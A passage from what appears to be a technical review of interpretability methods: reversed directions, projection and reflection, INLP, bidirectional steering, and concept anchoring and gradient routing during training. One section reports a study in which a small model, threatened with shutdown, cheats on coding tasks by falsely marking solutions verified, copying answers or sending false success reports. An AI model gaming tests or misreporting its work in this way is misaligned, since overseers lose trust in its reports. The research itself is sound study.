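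This neuron could write with either sign but effectively uses only one, so it isn't an example of a two-sided axis. A neuron that added w for hot text and −w for cold text would be much better evidence that the network treats temperature as one quantity. A researcher could look for one by separating each neuron's activations by sign and comparing what the two groups add. Small values also matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) discusses the role of "double-negative activations" in preserving a model's reasoning when weaker neuron activity is removed.

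### Reading the reversed direction

Collecting the inputs with the lowest readings along w is the most direct way to find out what −w represents. Hesse and colleagues do this for neurons. They use the value before the activation function is applied, because ReLU and similar functions remove the differences between negative readings.

The lowest readings in a dataset aren't necessarily negative. For the Hebrew feature, the bottom 20 inputs would be ordinary texts that happened to have slightly lower readings than the rest, and it would be easy to see a pattern in them. The researcher should check that the readings fall below neutral by more than neutral texts usually vary. It also helps to describe each end without seeing the other, as Wieciech and colleagues did in their audit. They used eight of the strongest excerpts and four random ones from each side, so the descriptions didn't depend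 only on extreme cases. Their random pairings provide a baseline for how often unrelated texts look like opposites.

Searching a dataset can only find text that is already in it. MAEMs, which appeared in November 2026, are models that write text to match a given direction. A researcher could give a MAEM both w and −w, then run the new texts through the original network to check that their readings lie on opposite sides of neutral. If −w represents cold, the text for −w should be about cold things even if the researcher never used the word "cold".

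MAEMs appear to be untested on reversed directions. A model that has to write something may produce fluent text for a direction that represents nothing, so the test should include the reverse of a one-sided feature such as Hebrew script. If the text for that direction looks just as meaningful as the text for −w, then the text for −w is weak evidence that cold is a real pole.

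## Testing a direction and its reverse by intervention

Text at the low end of a direction w suggests what −w represents, but doesn't show whether the network uses it. To test this, a researcher changes the activation while the model runs and observes the effect on the output.

### Four ways to change an activation

Adding or subtracting a fixed amount of w moves every activation the same distance. When we project out w or reflect along it, the distance depends on the activation's reading, r = w · (h − m). The table applies all four interventions to the running example, where the hot sentence has a reading of 3 and the cold one has a reading of −1.

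| Operation | Formula | Hot sentence | Cold sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 units | h + 2w | 5 | 1 |
| Subtract 2 units | h − 2w | 1 | −3 |
| Project out | h − rw | 0 | 0 |
| Reflect | h − 2rw | −3 | 1 |

Subtracting makes the cold sentence colder, whereas reflecting swaps hot and cold. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that a developer can build projection or reflection into a model's weights, so the altered model runs as fast as the original.

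Projection and reflection should also cause different mistakes. A model that has to choose between "hot" and "cold" should be right about half the time if projection removes its temperature feature, and wrong nearly every time if reflection reverses it.

### Removing a feature one direction at a time

Projecting out one direction often leaves part of a feature behind. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove the rest:

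1. Train a linear classifier to read the feature.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

Each projection moves the activations into the classifier's null space, where its score is zero. For a feature with two values, each round removes one direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so INLP had removed only the information a linear classifier could use.

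The earlier food example shows why one round of INLP may not be enough. The probe's direction was (0.8, −0.6), tilted away from temperature. Projecting it out leaves only each sentence's position along the food direction, which is −4.4, 0.6 and 5.6 for the hot sentences and −5.6, −0.6 and 4.4 for the cold ones. The hot sentences are still 1.2 higher on average, so INLP needs a second round, which in two dimensions also deletes food. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), instead leaves −4, 0 and 4 for both groups, which removes temperature completely and keeps food.

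Projecting out the difference of means works for any two groups. If activations have no covariance with the labels, a linear predictor can't use them to reduce its squared error. That covariance is proportional to the difference of means, so projecting out this one direction makes it zero. In an experiment on word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection removed linear gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

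### Turning singular into plural

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used INLP directions for reflection. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. In sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", they hid the main verb and checked whether BERT preferred "is" or "are". INLP gave them up to eight directions, b₁ to b₈, that distinguished singular subjects from plural ones. They then changed the activations to

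h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₈b₈), where λⱼ = h · bⱼ.

Setting α to 1 projects the directions out, and setting it to 2 reflects them. The largest effect came from setting α to 5, which turns each component λ into −4λ. Applying this at every position in layer 8 changed BERT from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect. Just destroying the number information would have left it about 50% correct.

The formula measures from raw zero instead of a chosen reference point. If the singular and plural readings had both been positive, the intervention would have made both negative, and BERT should have treated all subjects as having the same number. The reversal therefore suggests that the two readings lay on opposite sides of raw zero. The reversal doesn't rule out two separate features, and neither do the swaps of sentiment between film reviews.

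The effect depended heavily on the position and layer of the intervention. Changing only the subject's activation in layer 8 left BERT 57.5% correct. Some sentences had a second clue, such as "admires" in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", and in those, changing the subject alone had no effect. Without such a clue, changing the subject alone in layers 0–6 made almost every answer wrong. In the last three layers, directions learned from the subject had no effect, but directions learned at the verb's position reduced accuracy to 7.6% in layer 12. An intervention can therefore fail because it is in the wrong place, even if the model uses the feature.

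Hao and Linzen also tested words other than nouns and verbs. Reflecting their activations along the number directions didn't affect how well BERT predicted these words, while reflecting them along eight random directions raised perplexity by a factor of 52.8 on average. This is strong evidence that the number directions encode little besides number.

A reflection sends each activation to the opposite side from where it started. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, instead sent every activation to a side they chose. For one direction b with component λ, and with h₀ as the part of the activation perpendicular to b, the two versions are

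h⁺ = h₀ + α|λ|b

h⁻ = h₀ − α|λ|b.

The feature tested was whether a word belongs to a relative clause, such as "the officers love" in "The skater the officers love is happy". If BERT represents "is" as inside the clause, it should make that verb agree with "officers" instead of "skater". Classifiers could detect this feature at every layer, but only the middle layers used it in the way grammar predicts.

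### What a two-sided axis predicts

If hot and cold are two ends of an axis that a model uses, adding w should make its text hotter and subtracting w should make it colder. Adding or subtracting more of w should have a larger effect, up to some limit, and the model's unrelated abilities should remain intact.

Published experiments often test only part of this. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it chose between activities. A "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo ratings, which are computed from pairwise choices, by an average of 212 points, and a "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's effect correlated strongly (0.85) with how well its readings had predicted the model's unsteered preferences. But "blissful" and "hostile" are separate vectors,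 so the experiment didn't test one vector and its reverse. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) did test a reverse, by subtracting an SAE direction that had been used to encourage checking an answer in several ways. This reduced such checks from 13 to 9 per response.

The effects of a direction and its reverse don't have to be equally large. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026), steering moved models further towards resisting correction than towards accepting it, because the unsteered models already accepted correction most of the time. Steering towards a concept can also have the reverse effect, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) calls concepts for which this happens "anti-steerable".

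Side effects have to be measured separately, because the similarity between two directions doesn't predict them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changed another. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry, because it has the same value whichever behaviour is steered.

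Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested both signs at several strengths. The table gives their results for two SAE latents in Qwen3-1.7B. For scale, the average activation had a length of about 1,577.

| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer" latent: responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
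| "Humans creating art" latent: responses with philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The art latent behaves much like a two-sided control, but steering with the disclaimer latent reduces disclaimers in both directions. At +500, Qwen often replaced phrases such as "I don't have feelings" with musings about contemplation, though 84 of 96 responses were heavily repetitive. Subtracting 200 units of a similar latent in Gemma-2-2B kept the text readable while reducing disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and increasing the share of responses in which the model called itself "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Neither the musings nor the use of "we" is an obvious opposite of a disclaimer.

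### When both signs have the same effect

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a follow-up to the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, reports a similar problem with cheating. One researcher gave Gemma-2-2B coding tasks that it had supposedly failed seven times and threatened it with shutdown if it failed again. The model could cheat, for example by setting a variable that falsely marked its solution as verified.

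The researcher found an SAE latent that predicted cheating. Setting it to zero and setting it to a high value each raised the cheating rate by about 25 percentage points. If the latent simply controlled cheating, the two interventions should have had opposite effects.

Splitting such results into two parts makes them easier to compare:

signed effect = (rate with +w − rate with −w) / 2

shared effect = (rate with +w + rate with −w) / 2 − unsteered rate

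A two-sided control should have a large signed effect. In the SAE experiment, treating removal as the reverse of injection, the signed effect is about 0 and the shared effect about 25. The study's other results include both kinds:

| Vector and way of cheating | With −w | Unsteered | With +w | Signed effect | Shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and confident, falsely marking the solution as verified | 4% | 26% | 44% | 20 | −2 |
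| Calm and confident, copying stored answers | 0% | 46% | 8% | 4 | −42 |
| Authorised action, sending a false success report | 20% | 65% | 72% | 26 | −19 |

Adding and subtracting the same calm-and-confident vector have opposite effects on one task, but both suppress cheating on another. Whether reversing a direction reverses its effect can therefore depend on the task.

A large shared effect has several possible explanations. The intervention may disrupt the model's reasoning in general, which is how the researcher interprets the SAE result. The behaviour may already be near its peak in the unsteered model, as with Qwen's disclaimers, so that steering in either direction reduces it. Or the two signs may activate different features that affect the behaviour in the same way.

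Reducing the strength helps to distinguish disruption from a true reversal. If the rate changes smoothly with the strength a, it is approximately f₀ + ba + ca² for small a, where ba is the signed effect and ca² is the shared effect. Halving the strength halves the signed effect but cuts the shared effect to a quarter, so a real two-way control should become clearer at lower strengths. If the shared effect comes only from disruption, a random vector of the same length should also produce it.

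The evidence from this study is thin. It covers one 2-billion-parameter model, and language models judged whether the responses cheated. Two judges agreed only moderately, and the researcher trusts only differences above about 15 points. The SAE result is a useful warning about same-way effects, but it isn't a good estimate of how common they are.

In the same study, subtracting the directions of probes that predicted cheating didn't consistently reduce cheating, even though adding other vectors had changed it substantially. According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing a direction can understate its role because other latents may carry the same information, and the model may recompute it from another token. Adding a strong signal in each direction avoids both problems, though it takes the activations outside their normal range.

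### How readily the model responds

Another test measures how strongly a model responds to changes along a direction. Language models barely respond to small changes in most directions. This could result from superposition, since later layers need to suppress interference between overlapping features while still responding to the features themselves. If so, a change along a real feature should start to have an effect at a smaller size than a change in a random direction.

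Interpretability researchers tested this on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They computed an English-to-Mandarin direction as a difference of means from thirty matched pairs of prompts. At an early layer, they rotated the last token's activation towards a chosen direction by a given angle, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. In all three models, the response began at much smaller angles for the English-to-Mandarin direction than for random directions or SAE latents, which mostly behaved like each other. Male-to-female and Python-to-Haskell directions gave similar results in Gemma. In Qwen, the response began at about the angle where Mandarin started appearing in the output, and at around 20 degrees about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

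A follow-up tested for "feature-specific error correction", the suppression of interference but not of real features, by comparing directions with mixtures of them. It modelled the response to a perturbation with components s₁ and s₂ along two directions as depending on

|s₁/k₁|ᵖ + |s₂/k₂|ᵖ,

where k₁ and k₂ are the sizes at which each direction triggers a response alone. If p is 2, an even mixture triggers a response at the same scaled size as either direction. If p is larger, the mixture has to be bigger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The average p was 2.42 for difference-of-means directions and 2.28 for highly active SAE latents. It was 2.03–2.05 for random directions, principal components and averages of differences between unrelated texts. By this formula, an even mixture of two difference-of-means directions has to be about 6% larger than either one alone, compared with less than 1%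 for random directions. This is a small difference, but for difference-of-means directions it appeared in models from six families, and it shrank as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones.

The two experiments measured different things, so their results for SAE latents don't conflict. A latent can need as large a change as a random direction and still be more effective than a mixture of latents.

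The researchers tentatively concluded that a p above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a feature. When they searched for directions with a high p, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The test also can't identify opposites by itself, because it measures only the size of the response, not its direction. To test a pair of poles, a researcher could record how the later activation changes after adding w and after subtracting it. If the model treats the poles as opposites, the two changes should have a cosine similarity near −1.

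### Different vectors with similar effects

Even if a vector and its reverse steer a model as expected, the model's own direction may be a different one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with a linear approximation. A small vector v changes the model's logits, the scores that determine the next token's probabilities, by about Jv, where J is a matrix of how quickly each logit changes with each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

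J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Suppose a model's output depends only on the temperature reading. Adding w or w + 5(0, 0, 1) would then change the output identically, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.20. This ambiguity is separate from the freedoms that training leaves open, because the weights stay fixed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed a classifier's rating of the trait by an average of 0.12–0.13 standard deviations, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component. The two vectors had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the ratings differed by at most about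 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine similarity was −0.54, the ratings differed by only 0.19.

These comparisons don't show that the outputs were the same, because their ratings would also be close if neither vector had much effect. Comparing v with −v would test for this, since opposite poles should produce clearly different ratings.

Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector also changed the logits considerably, moving them 54–105% as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this was only 47–73% of the distance between the logits from the steering vector and those from a random vector of the same length. But geometry alone predicts about 71%, because adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L, while replacing the steering vector with a nearly perpendicular random one of the same length moves it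 by √2 × L. Qwen's results, at 67–73%, are almost exactly what we would expect if the added directions mattered as much as any others. Llama's are lower, at 47–68%, so some of its directions may matter less.

The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than the paper's conclusion suggests, but the warning itself is sound, and Hewitt's artificial vectors support it.

Testing many prompts and comparing whole outputs, not just ratings of one trait, can leave fewer vectors that look equivalent. J depends on the prompt, so a component that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. In the example, adding (0, 0, 1) might not change how hot a sentence sounds, but it would change the answer to "What is this text about?"

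Natural text also constrains the direction, because activations for hot and cold sentences on new topics should differ mainly along it. A vector with a large inert component would fail this check. A candidate that passes should also be tested for steering, because AxBench found that methods that detect a feature equally well can steer very differently. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest requiring the features to be sparse, independent or stable across settings, but they didn't test whether this would identify a unique direction.

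### Controls for an intervention

An experiment on a direction and its reverse should include at least these controls:

- Random directions of equal length. They reveal how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related latents together, 7 of 72 responses contained meaningless placeholder codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 under random directions that disturbed the activations about equally. The random directions still reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, so they weren't harmless.
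- Shuffled labels. Swap hot and cold in a random half of the pairs, recompute the difference of means, and rescale it to the original length. If many shuffled vectors steer towards heat as well as the original does, the labels contributed little.
- Held-out topics. A vector computed from soup and baths should also work on weather and ovens.
- Both signs. Report the results for w, −w and no intervention, so that readers can calculate the signed and shared effects.
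- Several strengths. Include small ones, and check at each strength that the text is still readable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a standard check for repeated words and very short responses reported no failures in some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as usual.

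## Fixing a concept's direction during training

Every method so far searches a trained network, whose axes, signs and zeros are arbitrary. The search may miss some of the places where the network stores a concept. Another approach is to choose a direction before training, then train the network to represent the concept along it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) do this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* by adding a few terms to the training loss and labelling a tiny share of the examples.

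If training doesn't determine which axes a network uses, a researcher should be able to choose them with little loss in performance. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) supports this, reporting that a transformer adopted a random set of axes prescribed before training and that its performance on later tests didn't change.

### The terms of the loss

Fraser and Wielopolski tested their method on small autoencoders that reproduce colours. An encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into an activation z with four or five entries, and a decoder turns the activation back into a colour. Between the two, the network divides the activation by its length:

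ẑ = z / ‖z‖.

This normalisation places every activation on a sphere of radius one, so the dot product of two activations is also their cosine similarity. Training then minimises

reconstruction error + λ × separation + sum of (λ × concept term),

where each λ is the weight of its own term. The separation term is an average over all pairs of colours in a training batch:

separation = average of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰.

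Because the exponent is high, only the closest pairs contribute much to this term. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but a pair at 0.9 contributes only 0.00003. As written, the formula would also push exact opposites apart, because an even power removes the minus sign. The code in *Experiment 2.4.1*, one of the project's published notebooks, turns on an option called "shift" for this term, possibly to prevent this.

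The concept terms determine where red goes. Let v = (1, 0, 0, 0) be the direction chosen for red, and let ẑ₁ be an activation's first entry, which is its component along v. The three terms are

anchor = 1 − ẑ · v

anti-anchor = max(0, ẑ · (−v))

anti-subspace = ẑ₁².

| ẑ₁ | Anchor | Anti-anchor | Anti-subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
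| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The anchor applies only to examples labelled "red" and pulls them towards v. The other two terms apply to every example. The anti-anchor keeps the half of the sphere opposite red empty, and the anti-subspace term pulls examples towards zero from both ends of the axis, so it works against the anchor. Fraser and Wielopolski couldn't find constant weights that worked well in any of their experiments, and they vary the weights over the 1,500 training steps instead. The anti-subspace term is strong at first, to clear the axis, and falls almost to zero by step 750, while the anchor takes over from about step 200.

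The labels are deliberately sparse and noisy, to imitate automatic labels on web text. Each time a colour comes up in training, it gets the "red" label with probability

0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸,

where r, g and b are its red, green and blue values from 0 to 1. Pure red gets the label 8% of the time and orange 0.8% of the time. On average, this gave 83 labels among 96,064 training examples, which were repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours.

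### Removing red and damaging cyan

The first model had an anchor for red but neither of the two repelling terms. It also had about 108 labels for vivid colours, which pulled those colours towards the plane of the first two dimensions and produced a colour wheel.

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red from this model in two ways. Projection subtracts the component along v after normalisation. Almost nothing remains of red's activation, so they expected the decoder to produce a middle grey, with an error of

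[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 0.25.

The measured error was 0.28. Zeroing instead deletes the weights that write to and read from the first entry before normalisation, which then rescales what remains to length one. For example, an activation of (0.999, 0.03, −0.03, 0) would become (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0), so the small remaining entries determine the colour. If the result is a random colour, the expected error is 1/3.

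The table gives the increase in error for the anchored model and for a later model in which the repelling terms had cleared the axis. The values come from *Experiment 2.4.1* and *Experiment 2.9.1*.

| Colour | Anchored, projection | Anchored, zeroing | Cleared axis, zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Orange | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Yellow | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
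| Teal | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Azure | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grey | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the anchored model, zeroing the red dimension damaged cyan as much as red, and also damaged cyan's neighbours, teal and azure. The anchor had fixed only the red end of the axis, so other colours could use the rest of it, and cyan ended up at the opposite end. The colour wheel might have encouraged this arrangement but wasn't necessary for it, since zeroing still raised cyan's error by 0.25 in a model with only the red anchor and no labels for vivid colours.

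Projection spared cyan because Fraser and Wielopolski applied it only to activations with a positive component along v, as their appendix explains. An ordinary projection would have removed cyan's negative component too. The two columns therefore differ mainly in whether the intervention removes one pole or the whole axis. If a researcher anchored "hot" in a language model and then deleted its dimension, the model could lose "cold" as well.

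A one-sided projection also needs a meaningful sign and zero. The anchor fixed the sign by putting red at the positive end. The zero wasn't specified in this model, but greys ended up there, as their unchanged errors show.

Cyan also differs from the opposite in Hering's theory, which pairs red with green. Zeroing raised green's error by only 0.03. In the RGB values the network received, cyan is (0, 1, 1), and mixing it equally with red (1, 0, 0) gives middle grey. The network's opposite therefore follows the arrangement of its data. Fraser and Wielopolski make no claim about human colour perception.

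### Clearing the axis

Keeping colours away from the pole opposite red did not make zeroing selective when the project first tried it. In *Experiment 2.8*, an anti-anchor left nothing directly opposite red, and zeroing red's dimension then did little damage to cyan. But it damaged yellow, magenta and many mid-tones, and made most greys much too bright. The largest error for any colour was 0.74. According to the notebook, various pinks, greys and greens had moved into red's half of the sphere, because the colours had to go elsewhere on the sphere. Zeroing is selective only if unrelated colours lie near zero on red's dimension, and an empty opposite pole doesn't guarantee that.

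*Experiment 2.9* gave the network a fifth dimension and an extra layer in both the encoder and the decoder. It also used labels to keep pale and grey colours out of the first two dimensions. With the extra dimension and layers, zeroing affected mainly red and its neighbours. The final version replaced those labels with the anti-subspace term, so only red needed labels. Red's error rose to 0.34, against a predicted 0.33, with no measurable damage to cyan.

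The match with the prediction is weaker evidence than it seems. Turning red into black, yellow or magenta also gives an error of exactly 1/3, because each changes one of the three colour values from one extreme to the other. In the anchored model, red's total error after zeroing was 0.3333, so red more likely became one of these colours than a random one. Fraser and Wielopolski call 0.25 and 0.33 theoretical bounds, but the measured errors exceed both, so these two figures are better understood as estimates that depend on what the decoder outputs for an unfamiliar activation.

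The gradual change in error across colours is stronger evidence that the geometry works as intended. Projection removes a component whose length is the cosine similarity with red, so the squared error should grow with the square of that similarity. Fraser and Wielopolski used a separate measure of each colour's similarity to red and found that this relationship explained 99% of the variation in error.

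These results come from the best of 60 training runs. Projection was reliable, explaining 95% of the variation on average and 88% in the worst run. For zeroing in the cleared model, the corresponding cubic relationship explained 86% on average but only 6% in the worst run. Fraser later reported that specifying what a deleted colour should turn into solved this problem.

Clearing the axis also changes what nulling could find. In the anchored model, cyan lies opposite red and could cancel it. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary by the researchers, shows the half of the sphere opposite red as empty in the cleared model, so no colour has a negative reading that could cancel red's. Both models have the same task and data and reproduce the colours accurately, but the terms in the loss determine whether red has an opposite.

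### Anchoring red in a transformer

In 2026, Fraser applied the method to a small transformer trained on equations such as "red + blue = purple". Its residual stream is a 64-dimensional vector, again normalised to length one. The vocabulary has 216 colours, from six levels each of red, green and blue, and each colour is a single token. The model never receives the colour values, but a linear probe could roughly recover the values for colours left out of the probe's training. The model had learned from the equations alone how colours relate to each other.

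Without an anchor, every colour was nearly perpendicular to each of the 64 axes, as random directions would be. This suggests there is room to place a few concepts by hand.

Fraser labelled about 0.12% of the equations as containing red, without indicating which token was red. Pure red accounted for only 31% of the labelled equations. At first, the anchor pulled every token in a labelled equation equally. The effect was too broad, so whenever the first colour was red, the other colour, the plus sign and the equals sign also pointed towards the anchor. The anchor also pulled unrelated colours along with red.

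Two changes corrected most of this. An anti-subspace term separated the other colours from the anchor again. Fraser replaced the average over tokens with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on the tokens already closest to the anchor. Most of the alignment then occurred at the red token itself. All the anchored models solved equations with accuracy within 0.02 of the unanchored model's.

This shows that an anchor can determine where a transformer represents a concept, with little loss in task performance. It doesn't show that the model uses that direction, or that it represents red only there. Fraser has announced experiments that remove the anchored direction but has not yet reported results. According to the project's code repository, *SCA2*, one planned experiment will test whether a model can lose the ability to complete an equation but still recognise whether a completed one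 is true.

A model's representation can also change while its accuracy stays the same. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes training every layer of a transformer to line up with the axes of the output. Scores on standard language tests stayed within their normal range, but the number of dimensions the model effectively used in its middle stage fell from about 25 to 14.

A model can represent the same concept in several places. In another of Fraser's experiments, a model learned equations with colour names and equations with numerical colour codes, but was never trained on equations that mixed the two. It solved both kinds well, using different representations for the same colours. An anchor trained only on the names might not move the representations of the codes.

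### Objections and replies

Some concepts need more than one dimension. For these, Fraser and Wielopolski use a subspace term, which penalises the squared entries of labelled examples outside a chosen set of dimensions. They used it to pull vivid colours into two dimensions and then zeroed both. The error rose by 0.33 for red, 0.31 for cyan, 0.19 for purple and 0.16 for lime, but black, grey and white were unaffected. They suggest reserving more dimensions than a concept is likely to need, though they call this speculative. With a reserved plane, a researcher knows where to look for hue but must still measure directions within the plane to find what lies opposite red.

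Anchoring also needs extra training. The researchers concede that 96,064 examples is a lot for such a simple network, but they expect the overall increase to be modest in larger models, where anchored concepts would be a much smaller part of what the model learns. The weights on the concept terms also need tuning by hand. The cleared model needed ten settings for when each term should strengthen or fade.

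Training on a model's internal states might teach it to hide a concept. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* argues against this because the model is penalised only for representing red in the wrong place, not for representing it at all. This addresses the incentive, but it doesn't rule out a second copy of the concept. In the colour autoencoder, an activation that points exactly along v can't contain a second copy, because its other entries are all zero. An activation with a component of 0.8 along v still has a component of length 0.6 in the remaining dimensions, which could contain more information about red.

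This matters more in a language model. Each input to the autoencoder is a single colour, so red can take up the whole activation. The activation for "hot" in a sentence also has to represent grammar, topic and context. Pulling it all the way to an anchor would erase them, so a useful anchor can require only partial alignment. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that similarity between concepts is also much clearer for colours than for language, where it depends on context and where labels are subjective.

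Researchers can anchor only the concepts they have thought of, and this is the hardest limitation to overcome. Fraser and Wielopolski argue that relatively few of a large model's features matter for safety, so a handful of anchors could cover important ones. To find a danger that nobody anticipated, researchers would still have to search the trained model. An unanticipated concept can also end up on an anchored axis, as cyan did.

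### Gradient routing

Gradient routing also puts a concept in a chosen place, but it does so by controlling which parts of the network learn from which examples. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) leave the network's ordinary computation unchanged but multiply the gradients during training by a mask that depends on the example. Learning proceeds as usual where the mask is 1, but a 0 stops the example from changing the weights through that route.

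In the first experiment, an autoencoder compressed each image of a handwritten digit to 32 numbers. Training on digits 0–4 could update only the top half of these numbers, and training on digits 5–9 only the bottom half. The loss also penalized large values of these numbers. To check the split, a separate decoder was trained on the bottom half alone. It reproduced 5–9 but gave nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

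They then trained a 303-million-parameter language model. Whenever the next word was "California", the mask in layers 6–18 blocked learning through every entry of the residual stream except one. After training, adding a single number to that entry steered the model towards text about California. The model's output word vector for "California" was the most closely aligned with the entry, but those for "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were also among the most closely aligned, although the mask had never applied to those words.

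Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related examples absorption. It helps when labels are incomplete, because the chosen part of the network also learns related unlabelled material. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, they routed stories about forests and trees to extra neurons and then deleted those neurons. When only some of these stories were labelled, this removed the topic better than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a later version that removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and damaged other knowledge less than data filtering did. The removal also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by further training, though the method uses more computing power.

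The evidence from language models is stronger for gradient routing than for Sparse Concept Anchoring, but anchoring gives more direct control over the geometry. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* acknowledges that the original paper should have discussed gradient routing.

Absorption makes it harder to specify one exact feature, since deleting the California entry might also affect Oregon. Other words can also use the entry during training, because the mask doesn't reserve it for California. As with the red anchor, the entry's negative end could represent something unrelated to California. A researcher would have to check that end before deleting the entry or treating its two ends as opposites.
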